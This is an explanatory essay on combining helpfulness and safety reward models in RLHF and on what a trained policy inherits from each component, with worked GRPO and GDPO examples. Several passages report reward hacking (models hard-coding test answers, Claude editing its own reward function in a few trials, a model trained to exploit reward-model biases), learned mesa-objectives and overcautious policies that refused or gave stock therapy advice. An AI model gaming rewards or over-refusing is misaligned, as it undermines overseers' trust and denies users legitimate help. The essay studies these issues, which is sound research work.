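# Whether a policy trained on a summed or gated reward can inherit the reward's components

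## Background on how two reward models become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences between its answers. Developers usually want the model to do what users ask without helping anyone cause harm. Many of them score each answer separately for helpfulness and safety, combine the two scores into a single number, and train the model on that number. It is unclear whether the trained model ends up with something like separate parts for helpfulness and safety.

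### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's question. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

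In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. A whole response counts as one action, and the episode ends once the complete response receives its single score.

Comparisons suit cases where people have intuitions that they can easily voice but could hardly write down as a rule. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of Anthropic's method, showed crowdworkers two responses at each turn of a conversation and had them pick one. They then trained the reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

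P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises this to about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change the predictions. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

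The judges can also be language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model. That earlier model judged each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

### Why developers train two reward models

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), OpenAI's account of the safety training behind GPT-5, discusses a user who asks for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user may well run firework displays. A helpfulness reward model should give a high score to a response that includes every figure, because that is what the user asked for. A safety reward model should give the same response a low score, because the figures would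 also help someone planning harm. If the response instead withholds the figures and points to the safety standards for licensed displays, the helpfulness score should fall and the safety score should rise. OpenAI's older model o3 answered this prompt in full, while GPT-5 gave the more guarded response.

Bai and colleagues measured how much the two aims conflict. Some of their crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary writing and planning and picked the better response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other, so its scores for one aim tended to rank responses backwards for the other. If what it learned had simply failed to carry over, it would have performed near chance.

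This alone does not justify keeping two models, because Bai and colleagues trained a single one on a mixture of both datasets and it learned both lessons, with larger models doing so better. A second model adds control over the balance. Early in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as advising therapy whenever a user voiced any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since a flat refusal earns a good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while being useful is hard. With only one score, they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A developer with two scores can instead change their weights directly.

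The split also has some experimental support. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate task reward for harmless ones gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than one general preference reward for all prompts. This is one recipe, and its safety score came from a moderation classifier, so the result supports splitting the scores more than it supports any particular way of building them.

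Two reward models can also learn from different kinds of data. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses and its safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". A one-point increase in one model's score is not necessarily equivalent to a one-point increase in the other's.

### How a score changes the policy

The policy has a very large set of adjustable parameters, written θ, and training shifts them in the direction that raises the expected score. Sampled text stands between the parameters and the score, so ordinary differentiation cannot simply run through from one to the other. The policy gradient gets round this with a piece of calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected score then becomes an average over responses that the policy itself writes, and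 a modest sample is enough to estimate it:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

J(θ) is the expected score, and E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely after prompt x. A(x, y) is the advantage, which is how much better y scored than expected for that prompt. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a strength depending on the advantage's size.

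Training uses how much better than expected a response scored, rather than its raw score, because this makes the gradient much less noisy. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the gradient unchanged on average. Probabilities sum to one, so a push that is equal for every response cancels out. Without the baseline, if every response to an easy prompt scored between 8 and 9, the raw scores would push all of them up, and which rose most would depend only on which ones happened to be sampled.

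The two most familiar algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns a value function that predicts the score and uses the prediction as the baseline. PPO also clips each step so that the policy gains nothing by moving a probability more than a set fraction (20%, say) from its old value. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping but drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation.

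PPO uses its value function to give each token (a word or piece of a word) its own advantage, while GRPO in its usual form gives every token in a response the same advantage. In both cases, the reward model gives a single score for the whole response. *DeepSeekMath* writes PPO, GRPO and four other training methods, including plain supervised fine-tuning, as a coefficient times the gradient of a log-probability. The methods differ in where the responses come from and how they compute the coefficient.

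### The KL penalty and its ideal policy

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to produce responses that score well without being good. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparison data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later diverged, with the model used for training giving higher scores.

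A common safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The aim becomes:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it go after reward. The problem has an exact solution, which Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, write in this form:

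π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π* is the best possible policy under the penalty. Z(x) is the total of the numerator over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. So π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β): take the reference policy's probability for a response, then multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

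*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that π* is the only solution. For a single prompt, substituting π* into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy does not affect log Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*.

Suppose the reference policy is four times as likely to give the full pyrotechnic calculations as the guarded answer, the guarded answer has a reward 0.6 higher, and β is 0.3. The higher reward multiplies the odds of the guarded answer by exp(0.6/0.3), or about 7.4. Those odds start at 1 to 4, so the ideal policy gives the guarded answer about 1.8 times as often as the full one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this calculation as a Bayesian update, with π_ref as the prior and the reward as evidence. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore keeps zero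 probability, however high its reward.

Real training runs do not reach this optimum, so the formula is best read as a description of where a given reward pulls the policy. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary. DeepSeek used the same value for R1 and also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which changes the optimum. With β that small, π* would put nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt, and practical training stops far short of that. Lambert adds that KL penalties have become less common as the field has turned to reasoning models, and that many training codebases now disable them.

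### Three ways to make one number out of two

Each separate score, such as helpfulness or safety, is a component, and the single number used in training is the combined reward. The simplest combination is a sum with fixed weights, which *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the prevailing practice for training on several rewards. A gate is a rule that decides which component counts for a given prompt or response. In Meta's Llama 2, for example, the safety score replaces the helpfulness score when it is low. Safe RLHF treats harmlessness as a constraint, with a weight on harm that rises while the policy's average harmfulness is above a limit and falls once it is below. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) contrasts this approach with heuristic combinations like those above.

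Current systems still train on two scores, with variations. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe response received zero reward however helpful it was. DeepSeek assigned each general query to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset and applied only the matching reward model.

In this example, the policy writes four responses to the earlier pyrotechnics prompt, with the invented scores below. The developer adds each response's two scores with equal weight, and GRPO turns the sums into advantages. The sums have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.23.

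| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculations | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.85 |
| Some of the figures, with warnings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.43 |
| Safety standards and general guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | +1.71 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.43 |

The update makes the general guidance more likely and the other three responses less likely. The partial answer and the bare refusal get the same advantage, although the first lost points on safety and the second on helpfulness. The update uses only the last column, which doesn't show where each response lost points.

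Yu and colleagues rearrange the closed-form optimum to express the reward in terms of the optimal and reference policies: r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Someone who had both policies could therefore work out the combined reward up to a constant for each prompt, but the formula does not separate that reward into its two components.

Still, each update depends on the gradient of the log-probability as well as the advantage, and that gradient varies with the prompt and the response. Over a long run, prompts where safety determines the score, such as a request for a weapon, may change different parts of the network than prompts where helpfulness does, such as a request for a poem. The two components might therefore leave separate traces in the policy, even though it receives only one number per response.

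## What it means for a policy to inherit a reward component

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score, and the policy then declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. One might naturally say that the policy has inherited the safety component. This could mean only that its behaviour agrees with the safety score, or it could mean that something in the network works to prevent harm wherever harm comes up. The first claim is fairly easy to check but implies very little about the second. Two other useful claims are stronger than the first and weaker than the second.

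### Four senses of inheriting

A policy inherits a reward component in the weakest sense if it tracks the component, meaning that its behaviour varies with what the component scores. Given two responses that are about equally helpful, a policy that tracks safety gives more probability to the one with the higher safety score. A developer can test this by comparing the probabilities across many such pairs. If the policy favours the less safe response about as often as the safer one, it doesn't track safety.

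A stronger claim is that the policy has a feature-conditioned sub-policy, a pattern of response that switches on when a particular feature is present. For safety, the feature might be that a request is harmful, and the pattern might be to decline and offer something safer. The test uses matched prompts, such as how to get into one's own locked car and how to get into a stranger's. The pattern should switch on and off with the feature, even on topics absent from training. If it follows another cue, such as the word "kill" in a question about ending a computer process, the sub-policy doesn't match the reward component.

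A policy can track safety without any such switch. It might add a mild caution to every answer, even a poem, and so raise its safety score slightly on each one. The policies in Bai and colleagues' project that recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure did have a switch, but it responded to sensitive topics in general, a much broader category than harm.

In their summary of a research programme called shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 describe shards, which are close to sub-policies. A shard is a computation that activates in particular contexts and steers behaviour, and reinforcement makes it more likely to activate again on similar inputs. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward centre and so strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Under shard theory, these computations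 exist inside the network, which the matched-prompt test can't establish because it measures only behaviour.

A separable mechanism is a part of the network that can be changed to alter one component's behaviour without altering the other's. Showing that a mechanism is separable requires an intervention, such as switching it off. If the policy then complies with harmful requests that it used to refuse, and still answers ordinary requests as well as before, the mechanism is separable. If every change that removes the refusals also makes the ordinary answers worse, that is evidence against separability, but only for the parts and methods tried.

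A policy can have a reliable sub-policy without a separable mechanism for it. For example, a network could use a single estimate of the user's purpose both to decide whether to help and to work out what a helpful answer would contain. It would correctly refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Removing the estimate would stop the refusals, but it would also make the network misunderstand ordinary questions.

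In the strongest sense, a policy inherits a reward component as a drive, which is a lasting internal state that pushes towards one kind of outcome, even in new situations and when other drives push against it. Suppose a policy working as an agent is tidying a company's files and finds a script that will publish customers' home addresses overnight. Nobody has made a harmful request, so the agent has nothing to refuse. A drive towards safety should still lead it to raise the alarm, even if this interferes with its assigned job, and to return to the problem later if the first warning fails. If the agent keeps tidying, even though it can explain when asked that publishing the addresses would hurt people, that counts against a drive. It may still have a separable mechanism for refusing harmful requests. Philosophers disagree about how much a desire requires beyond such a drive.

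*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which was designed to keep water in but does not itself search for ways to do so. The paper distinguishes a system's behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from what it does, from its mesa-objective, the goal it uses to choose between outputs. In another example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to reach either doors or red things. Both goals earn full reward until a maze has a blue door. Safety training has the same problem if all its harmful prompts also share some superficial property.

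*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" to mean a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result, which can be as small as closing a bracket in a piece of code. The term is used to predict outputs and does not imply any particular mechanism inside the network. A policy could therefore have a motivation for safety in this sense without having a drive, or anything else stronger than a sub-policy.

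The four senses require progressively stronger evidence, but their order isn't strictly logical. A drive might be spread so widely through a network that no practical edit could isolate it.

### Three hard cases

A policy can earn the maximum possible reward on its training prompts without having a sub-policy for harm. One example is a table that stores the best-scoring response to every training prompt and passes all other prompts to the reference policy. On the training prompts, the table tracks the safety score and appears to have a sub-policy for harm, because it gives guarded answers to harmful prompts and full answers to harmless ones. But it chooses those answers by exact wording, so it passes a reworded harmful prompt to the reference policy even though the request is just as harmful.

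The table causes more trouble for the definition of a separable mechanism, because deleting its rows for harmful prompts would change only its safety behaviour. The definition should therefore also require the experimenter to choose the part to change using one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Switching off a real refusal mechanism should affect harmful requests in general, whereas deleting rows has no effect on prompts outside the table. Hubinger and colleagues note a similar triviality about goals, since even a brick perfectly achieves the objective of doing whatever it does.

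A second difficulty is that some rewards have no separate components to begin with. UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers reduce these to pairs with one preferred response, using the overall score or an average. Annotators can also combine the qualities themselves by giving each response a single rating. If they rated the four pyrotechnics responses in the earlier example 1.0, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.1, these ratings would equal the sums of the separate scores, so GRPO would compute the same advantages and make the same update. A policy would therefore acquire from the single ratings whatever structure it would acquire from the sum.

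A policy trained on ratings that blend safety with other qualities could have a separable mechanism for safety even though its reward never had a safety component. The policy would have inherited the annotators' concern for safety, which a developer could test by asking annotators to ignore safety and training a second policy on the new ratings. So finding a safety mechanism in a policy trained on the sum of two scores is no evidence that keeping the scores separate produced it.

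In the third case, the policy behaved safely before it was trained on the reward. A language model may already decline dangerous requests because of the text it was pretrained on. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that current models' behaviour seems to depend a good deal on pretraining even after reinforcement learning, partly because the policy never tries some behaviours that would have earned more reward. Such a policy might pass the test for a sub-policy or a separable mechanism, or even a drive, without inheriting anything from the safety score.

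A better way to measure what a reward component contributed to a policy is to compare the policy with one that had the same training without that component. This shows the component's contribution whether it created a behaviour or only preserved it. Comparing the policy before and after training can miss the second case. Suppose the reference policy declines a dangerous request nine times out of ten, β is 0.3, and the helpfulness score is 0.9 higher for complying than for declining. Training on helpfulness alone would ideally multiply the odds of complying by exp(0.9/0.3), or about 20, so the policy would comply 69% of the time. If a safety score that is 0.9 higher for declining is added, the two differences cancel and the ideal policy still declines nine times out of ten. Its behaviour is the same before and after training, but only because the safety score offset the helpfulness score.

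### What a component measures

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* describes composite rewards in which each reward model captures a different aspect of text quality, and developers can retrain or replace one without affecting the others. This defines a component in engineering terms, but it doesn't guarantee that a component called "helpfulness" measures helpfulness.

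ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues built on Llama-3 8B, has 19 outputs, or heads, each trained to predict one kind of rating. A small additional network sets each head's weight in the final score based on the prompt. Two heads predict helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues kept them separate because one was trained on ratings from 200 people in the United States and the other on ratings from GPT-4, which was given different instructions. They also found that most heads' scores rose with response length, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one to remove the correlation.

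An independent audit, published only as a forum post, checked how often each head gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. The auditor counted a head as valid if it did so at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and if the gap between the two scores was statistically reliable. On hh-rlhf, the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, 1 of the 19 heads passed. On two more structured datasets, 17 and 18 passed.

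| Pairs of responses | Heads counted as valid | Verbosity head correct | Complexity head correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (800 pairs) | 1 of 19 | 39% | 38% |
| RewardBench (2,985 pairs) | 17 of 19 | 54% | 50% |
| HelpSteer2, overall preference (799 pairs) | 18 of 19 | 58% | 61% |
| HelpSteer2, pairs differing mainly in the named quality | – | 95% | 86% |

The last row is the most informative. When two responses differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head nearly always picked the wordier one. Its poor result on hh-rlhf shows that people there didn't prefer longer answers, which is little evidence of whether the head measures length. The helpfulness head's 43% accuracy on hh-rlhf may also reflect the dataset, which includes harmlessness comparisons that a helpfulness score tends to rank backwards.

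The audit has serious weaknesses. Nobody has reviewed it, and the forum's automated moderation rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing. The auditor can't have applied the 65% bar to HelpSteer2, where the verbosity and complexity heads counted as valid at 58% and 61%. Two heads at about 60% on hh-rlhf counted as failures, so the contrast between 1 and 18 is exaggerated. The auditor also reports on heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness". Wang and colleagues don't use those names, so it is unclear which heads some of the figures describe. HelpSteer2 is the successor to a dataset used to train five of the heads, so good results there are less surprising than they look.

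Other work supports the general point. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate responses against ten safety rules, such as one on preventing discrimination. Some rules predicted people's choices much better than others, and accuracy tended to fall as a rule's ratings spread more evenly across the scale (the correlation was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another). Zang, Wei and colleagues, who developed the testing method Reward Auditor, found that reward models hold up well in objective domains but are brittle in subjective ones.

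Tests for inheritance should use the component's actual scores. If a head labelled "helpfulness" mostly rewards length, a policy that has become wordier has inherited that component in the tracking sense, but one that has become more useful without writing more has not.

### Representing the reward model and wanting reward

A policy represents the reward model if its internal activity contains enough information to predict the reward model's score. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the activity of small fine-tuned models to separate text the training favoured from text it disfavoured. The classifiers were at least 99.8% accurate, whether the models were tuned to be helpful and harmless or to be toxic. Because they worked equally well on models trained towards opposite goals, finding this distinction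 in a policy doesn't reveal which side the policy favours. A policy can also inherit a reward component without representing the reward model. For example, a refusal mechanism has to detect harmful requests, but it can work without estimating the safety score.

Here, a policy wants reward if it chooses actions because they will raise its reward. Such a policy would behave safely while a safety score counted towards its reward and would stop once it had good evidence that the score no longer counted, whereas a drive towards safety would persist.

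Training behaviour may not show whether a policy seeks reward or has inherited the reward's components. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that seeks reward could earn the maximum, and so could one with a suitable mixture of narrower motivations, perhaps one for each reward function. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that motives that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

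Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, argues in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that current models mostly exploit badly specified tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to tests, and rarely aim at the reward signal. Claude edited its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment that nudged it towards doing so. Still, Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning that involves it. Anthropic has also deliberately trained a model to exploit reward models' biases, and concluded from tests of how its behaviour generalised that it had internalised that aim.

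A policy that seeks reward could track both helpfulness and safety very closely, but it would have no drive towards either, because it would pursue only the combined reward.

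## What the gradient keeps of each reward and what it loses

A sceptic could object that a policy has no components to inherit, because training adds them together before it changes the policy at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward affects an update only through the advantage.
2. The advantage is a single number for each response, however many components went into it.
3. Therefore no component can leave its own trace in the policy.

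Both premises are nearly true of ordinary training. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a policy gradient in which the reward appears only through the advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves a version of the second premise for GRPO. If a developer adds the scores before computing the advantage, the scores affect the update only through their total, so many different combinations produce the same advantage. In the pyrotechnics example, the partial answer and the bare refusal both received −0.43.

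The conclusion doesn't follow, because the pattern of advantages across prompts can reveal the reward's components even though no single advantage does. Each advantage multiplies a log-probability gradient, which differs between prompts and between responses.

### The gradient of a sum

Let the combined reward be a plain sum of helpfulness and safety, r = r_H + r_S. The expected gradient then splits in two:

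E[(r_H + r_S) · ∇ log π] = E[r_H · ∇ log π] + E[r_S · ∇ log π]

The first term on the right is the gradient that helpfulness alone would give, and the second is the one that safety alone would give. The equality is exact. It still holds with fixed weights, which multiply each term, and with a baseline, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

In the pyrotechnics group, the partial answer scored 0.125 above average on helpfulness and 0.225 below average on safety, for a total of −0.1. The refusal scored 0.475 below average on helpfulness and 0.375 above average on safety, which also comes to −0.1. Training therefore pushes against both responses equally, but for opposite reasons. The two pushes still change the parameters differently, because one lowers the probability of a text full of warnings and figures and the other lowers the probability of a flat refusal.

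The gradient of a summed reward splits into one part per component for a single step from a given policy. Both components affect where the next step starts, so the finished policy is generally not the sum of two policies trained separately. Adam, a common optimiser, also scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a single step on the summed reward is generally not the sum of the steps each component would produce alone.

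### Two policies with the same behaviour

Suppose a policy can only comply or refuse, and half of its prompts are harmful. Complying earns a helpfulness score of 1 on every prompt and a safety score of −2 on harmful ones. Refusing earns 0 on both scores. The reference policy complies half the time, and the KL penalty has strength β = 1.

The policy's logit, the log-odds of complying, is θ0 + θ1 · harm, where harm is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise. Both parameters start at zero, so the policy starts out identical to the reference.

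At even odds, a small rise in the logit raises the probability of complying by a quarter as much. Every prompt uses θ0, and only the harmful half uses θ1. The helpfulness reward adds 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 to the gradient for θ0 and 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125 to the gradient for θ1. The safety reward of −2 applies only to the harmful half, so it adds 0.25 × (−2) × 0.5 = −0.25 to each.

| | θ0 (all prompts) | θ1 (harmful prompts) |
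|---|---|---|
| First gradient from helpfulness | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| First gradient from safety | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.125 |
| Value at the end of training | 1 | −2 |

The two components cancel on θ0 on the first step, but this is temporary and so doesn't support the sceptic. As θ1 falls, the policy refuses more harmful prompts, and those prompts contribute less to the gradient. The harmless prompts, where only helpfulness counts, then have the larger effect on θ0, and it starts to rise. Training ends at the closed-form solution. With even reference odds and β = 1, the ideal logit equals the combined reward for complying, which is 1 on harmless prompts and 1 − 2 = −1 on harmful ones, so θ0 = 1 and θ1 = −2.

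The policy complies with about 73% of harmless prompts and 27% of harmful ones. Setting θ1 to zero gives a policy that complies with about 73% of each kind, the same policy that training on helpfulness alone would have produced.

A second policy has two independent logits, one for harmless prompts and one for harmful prompts. Its first gradient is +0.125 on the harmless logit and +0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125 on the harmful logit. The logits end at +1 and −1, so the policy complies with 73% of harmless prompts and 27% of harmful ones, as the first policy does.

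The two policies behave identically on these two kinds of prompt, but only the first stores the components. The second policy's −1 is a total, and it would be the same if helpfulness were 3 and safety −4 on harmful prompts. Subtracting one logit from the other gives −2, but no parameter holds that number. Setting the harmful logit to zero yields 50% compliance, which matches neither component. To remove safety, the experimenter would have to set the logit to +1, which requires knowing beforehand what the policy would have learned from helpfulness alone.

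The match in the first policy depends partly on the choice of scores. If complying with harmful prompts earned only 0.5 for helpfulness, θ1 would end at −2.5 and mix the two components. Training would also give the same result with any other pair of scores that had the same totals, so θ1 reflects how the combined reward changes when harm is present.

### New prompts and features that coincide

The two policies behave differently on a prompt that falls between the training cases. Suppose a request is mildly harmful, with harm = 0.25. The first policy's logit is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so it complies about 62% of the time. If the safety score is proportional to harm, this is also the ideal compliance rate, and the policy reaches it without having trained on any such prompt.

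The second policy has no logit for this prompt. It complies 73% of the time if it treats the request as harmless and 27% of the time if it treats it as harmful. With an untrained logit, it would comply 50% of the time. Its training doesn't determine which of these happens. The first policy could still be wrong if the real safety score ignored mild harm and dropped sharply at some threshold.

To store the components, the policy also needs training prompts that separate them. If every training prompt is harmful, θ0 and θ1 always act together and receive identical gradients. Both end at −0.5, which gives the correct total of −1. On a harmless prompt, the policy then uses only θ0 and complies just 38% of the time, although no safety score penalised a harmless answer.

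A similar problem arises when harm coincides with another cue. Suppose the policy has a third parameter for whether the prompt mentions chemicals, and that in training all of the harmful prompts mention them and no others do. The penalty of −2 then splits into −1 on harm and −1 on chemicals. The policy now complies with half of all chemistry homework questions and half of all harmful requests that involve no chemicals. The maze agent had the same problem when it could have learned either doors or red things, but this policy divides what it learns equally between the two cues.

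Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the role of shared parameters in a real, though tiny, network. They use a known formula for how fast training changes the log-probability of response y to prompt x:

rate of change = average over prompts x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), K ]

The covariance is over the responses y′ the policy might give to x′. K is the inner product of two log-probability gradients, and it measures how much making y′ more likely after x′ also makes y more likely after x. Covariance is linear in the reward, so a sum of two components again contributes two separate terms. If each prompt has its own parameters, K is zero between different prompts, and training on one prompt doesn't change the policy on another.

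Li, Pandey and Chen trained a network with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. A deliberately faulty checker accepted the right answer plus one wrong answer on each of 64 problems. In one condition each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in another all 64 problems had the same one. On any single problem, the checker was equally faulty in both conditions. Before training, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. After training, their share was 2.5% when the wrong answers differed and 16% when they were all the same. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems with the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

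The 16% is an unreliable average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and whether wrong answers end above their starting level depends on the learning rate. The upward trend with sharing was much more reliable, and appeared at every learning rate at which training converged. The experiment shows that a network with shared parameters picks up a regularity in the reward that spans prompts, which is the step the sceptic's argument leaves out. It doesn't show two components settling into separate places, because it had only one reward.

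### What the standard deviation removes

The sceptic has a better case when it comes to GRPO's division of the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's combined rewards, because that divisor depends on both components at once. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that the variance of a sum equals the components' variances plus all the covariances between them. The update is therefore smaller when components tend to rise together and larger when they conflict.

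In the pyrotechnics group, the standard deviation is 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.39 for safety, but 0.23 for their sum, because responses that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. The response with full calculations scored 0.325 above average on helpfulness. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn that into +1.10 if the policy were trained on helpfulness alone, but it contributes +1.39 inside the sum. Helpfulness's contribution therefore depends on the safety scores of the other responses in the group.

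Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the reward differences. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses to one prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. Totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of (−0.7071, 0.7071), using the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size. A response that satisfies both rewards when the other satisfies neither therefore gets no more credit than one that is ahead by a single reward.

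For any one prompt, this changes only the strength of the update, but the first policy above was able to store the components because of that strength. If that policy were trained with GRPO, safety scores of −2 and −20 on harmful prompts would produce identical advantages, since refusing scores higher in both cases. The parameter θ1 could still record that harm matters, but not how much.

Three responses with totals (1, 1, 1) all receive an advantage of zero, even if the first two earned their point on one reward and the third earned it on the other. Unlike in the last case, the zero is correct for a plain sum, because the three responses are equally good by the developer's measure. Each component has a gradient, but the two cancel.

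Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a reward's small weight. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on long tasks with a large reward for success and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the success reward was the same for all of them, so nearly all the variation came from the bonus. The division then scaled the bonus up to full size. The runs collapsed at weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but succeeding at 1% of tasks or fewer. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

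The same arithmetic applies to helpfulness and safety. A developer might give safety a tenth of the weight of helpfulness, but on any prompt where the sampled responses are equally helpful, safety alone would determine the update, and its lower weight would not make the update smaller.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues propose GDPO, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately before adding the results. It then rescales these sums across the whole training batch. Reward totals of (0, 1) still give (−0.7071, 0.7071), but (0, 2) now gives (−1.4142, 1.4142).

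Applied to the pyrotechnics responses, before the batch step and with rounded figures, GDPO gives:

| Response | Helpfulness part | Safety part | GDPO total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculations | +1.10 | −1.35 | −0.24 | −0.85 |
| Some of the figures, with warnings | +0.42 | −0.58 | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| Safety standards and general guidance | +0.08 | +0.96 | +1.05 | +1.71 |
| Bare refusal | −1.61 | +0.96 | −0.65 | −0.43 |

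Under GDPO, the partial answer and the refusal no longer tie, but the refusal now has the lowest advantage of the four responses, even though the full calculations had the lowest combined reward. Helpfulness varied less than safety in this group, so dividing each reward by its own standard deviation gave helpfulness more weight. GDPO separates more cases than GRPO, but the relative weight of helpfulness and safety changes from prompt to prompt.

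The second premise also applies to GDPO, which still ends with one number per response. Liu, Dong and colleagues present the (1, 1, 1) case as one where GDPO preserves a difference that GRPO erases. Each reward's advantages are non-zero in that case, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed normalising each reward separately before GDPO did, because otherwise a reward that varies widely dominates one that varies little. The paper proves that, for unrelated rewards in large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Separate normalisation makes both 0.71. Dropping GRPO's division by the total's standard deviation wouldn't help, because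 dividing every total by the same number doesn't change the correlations.

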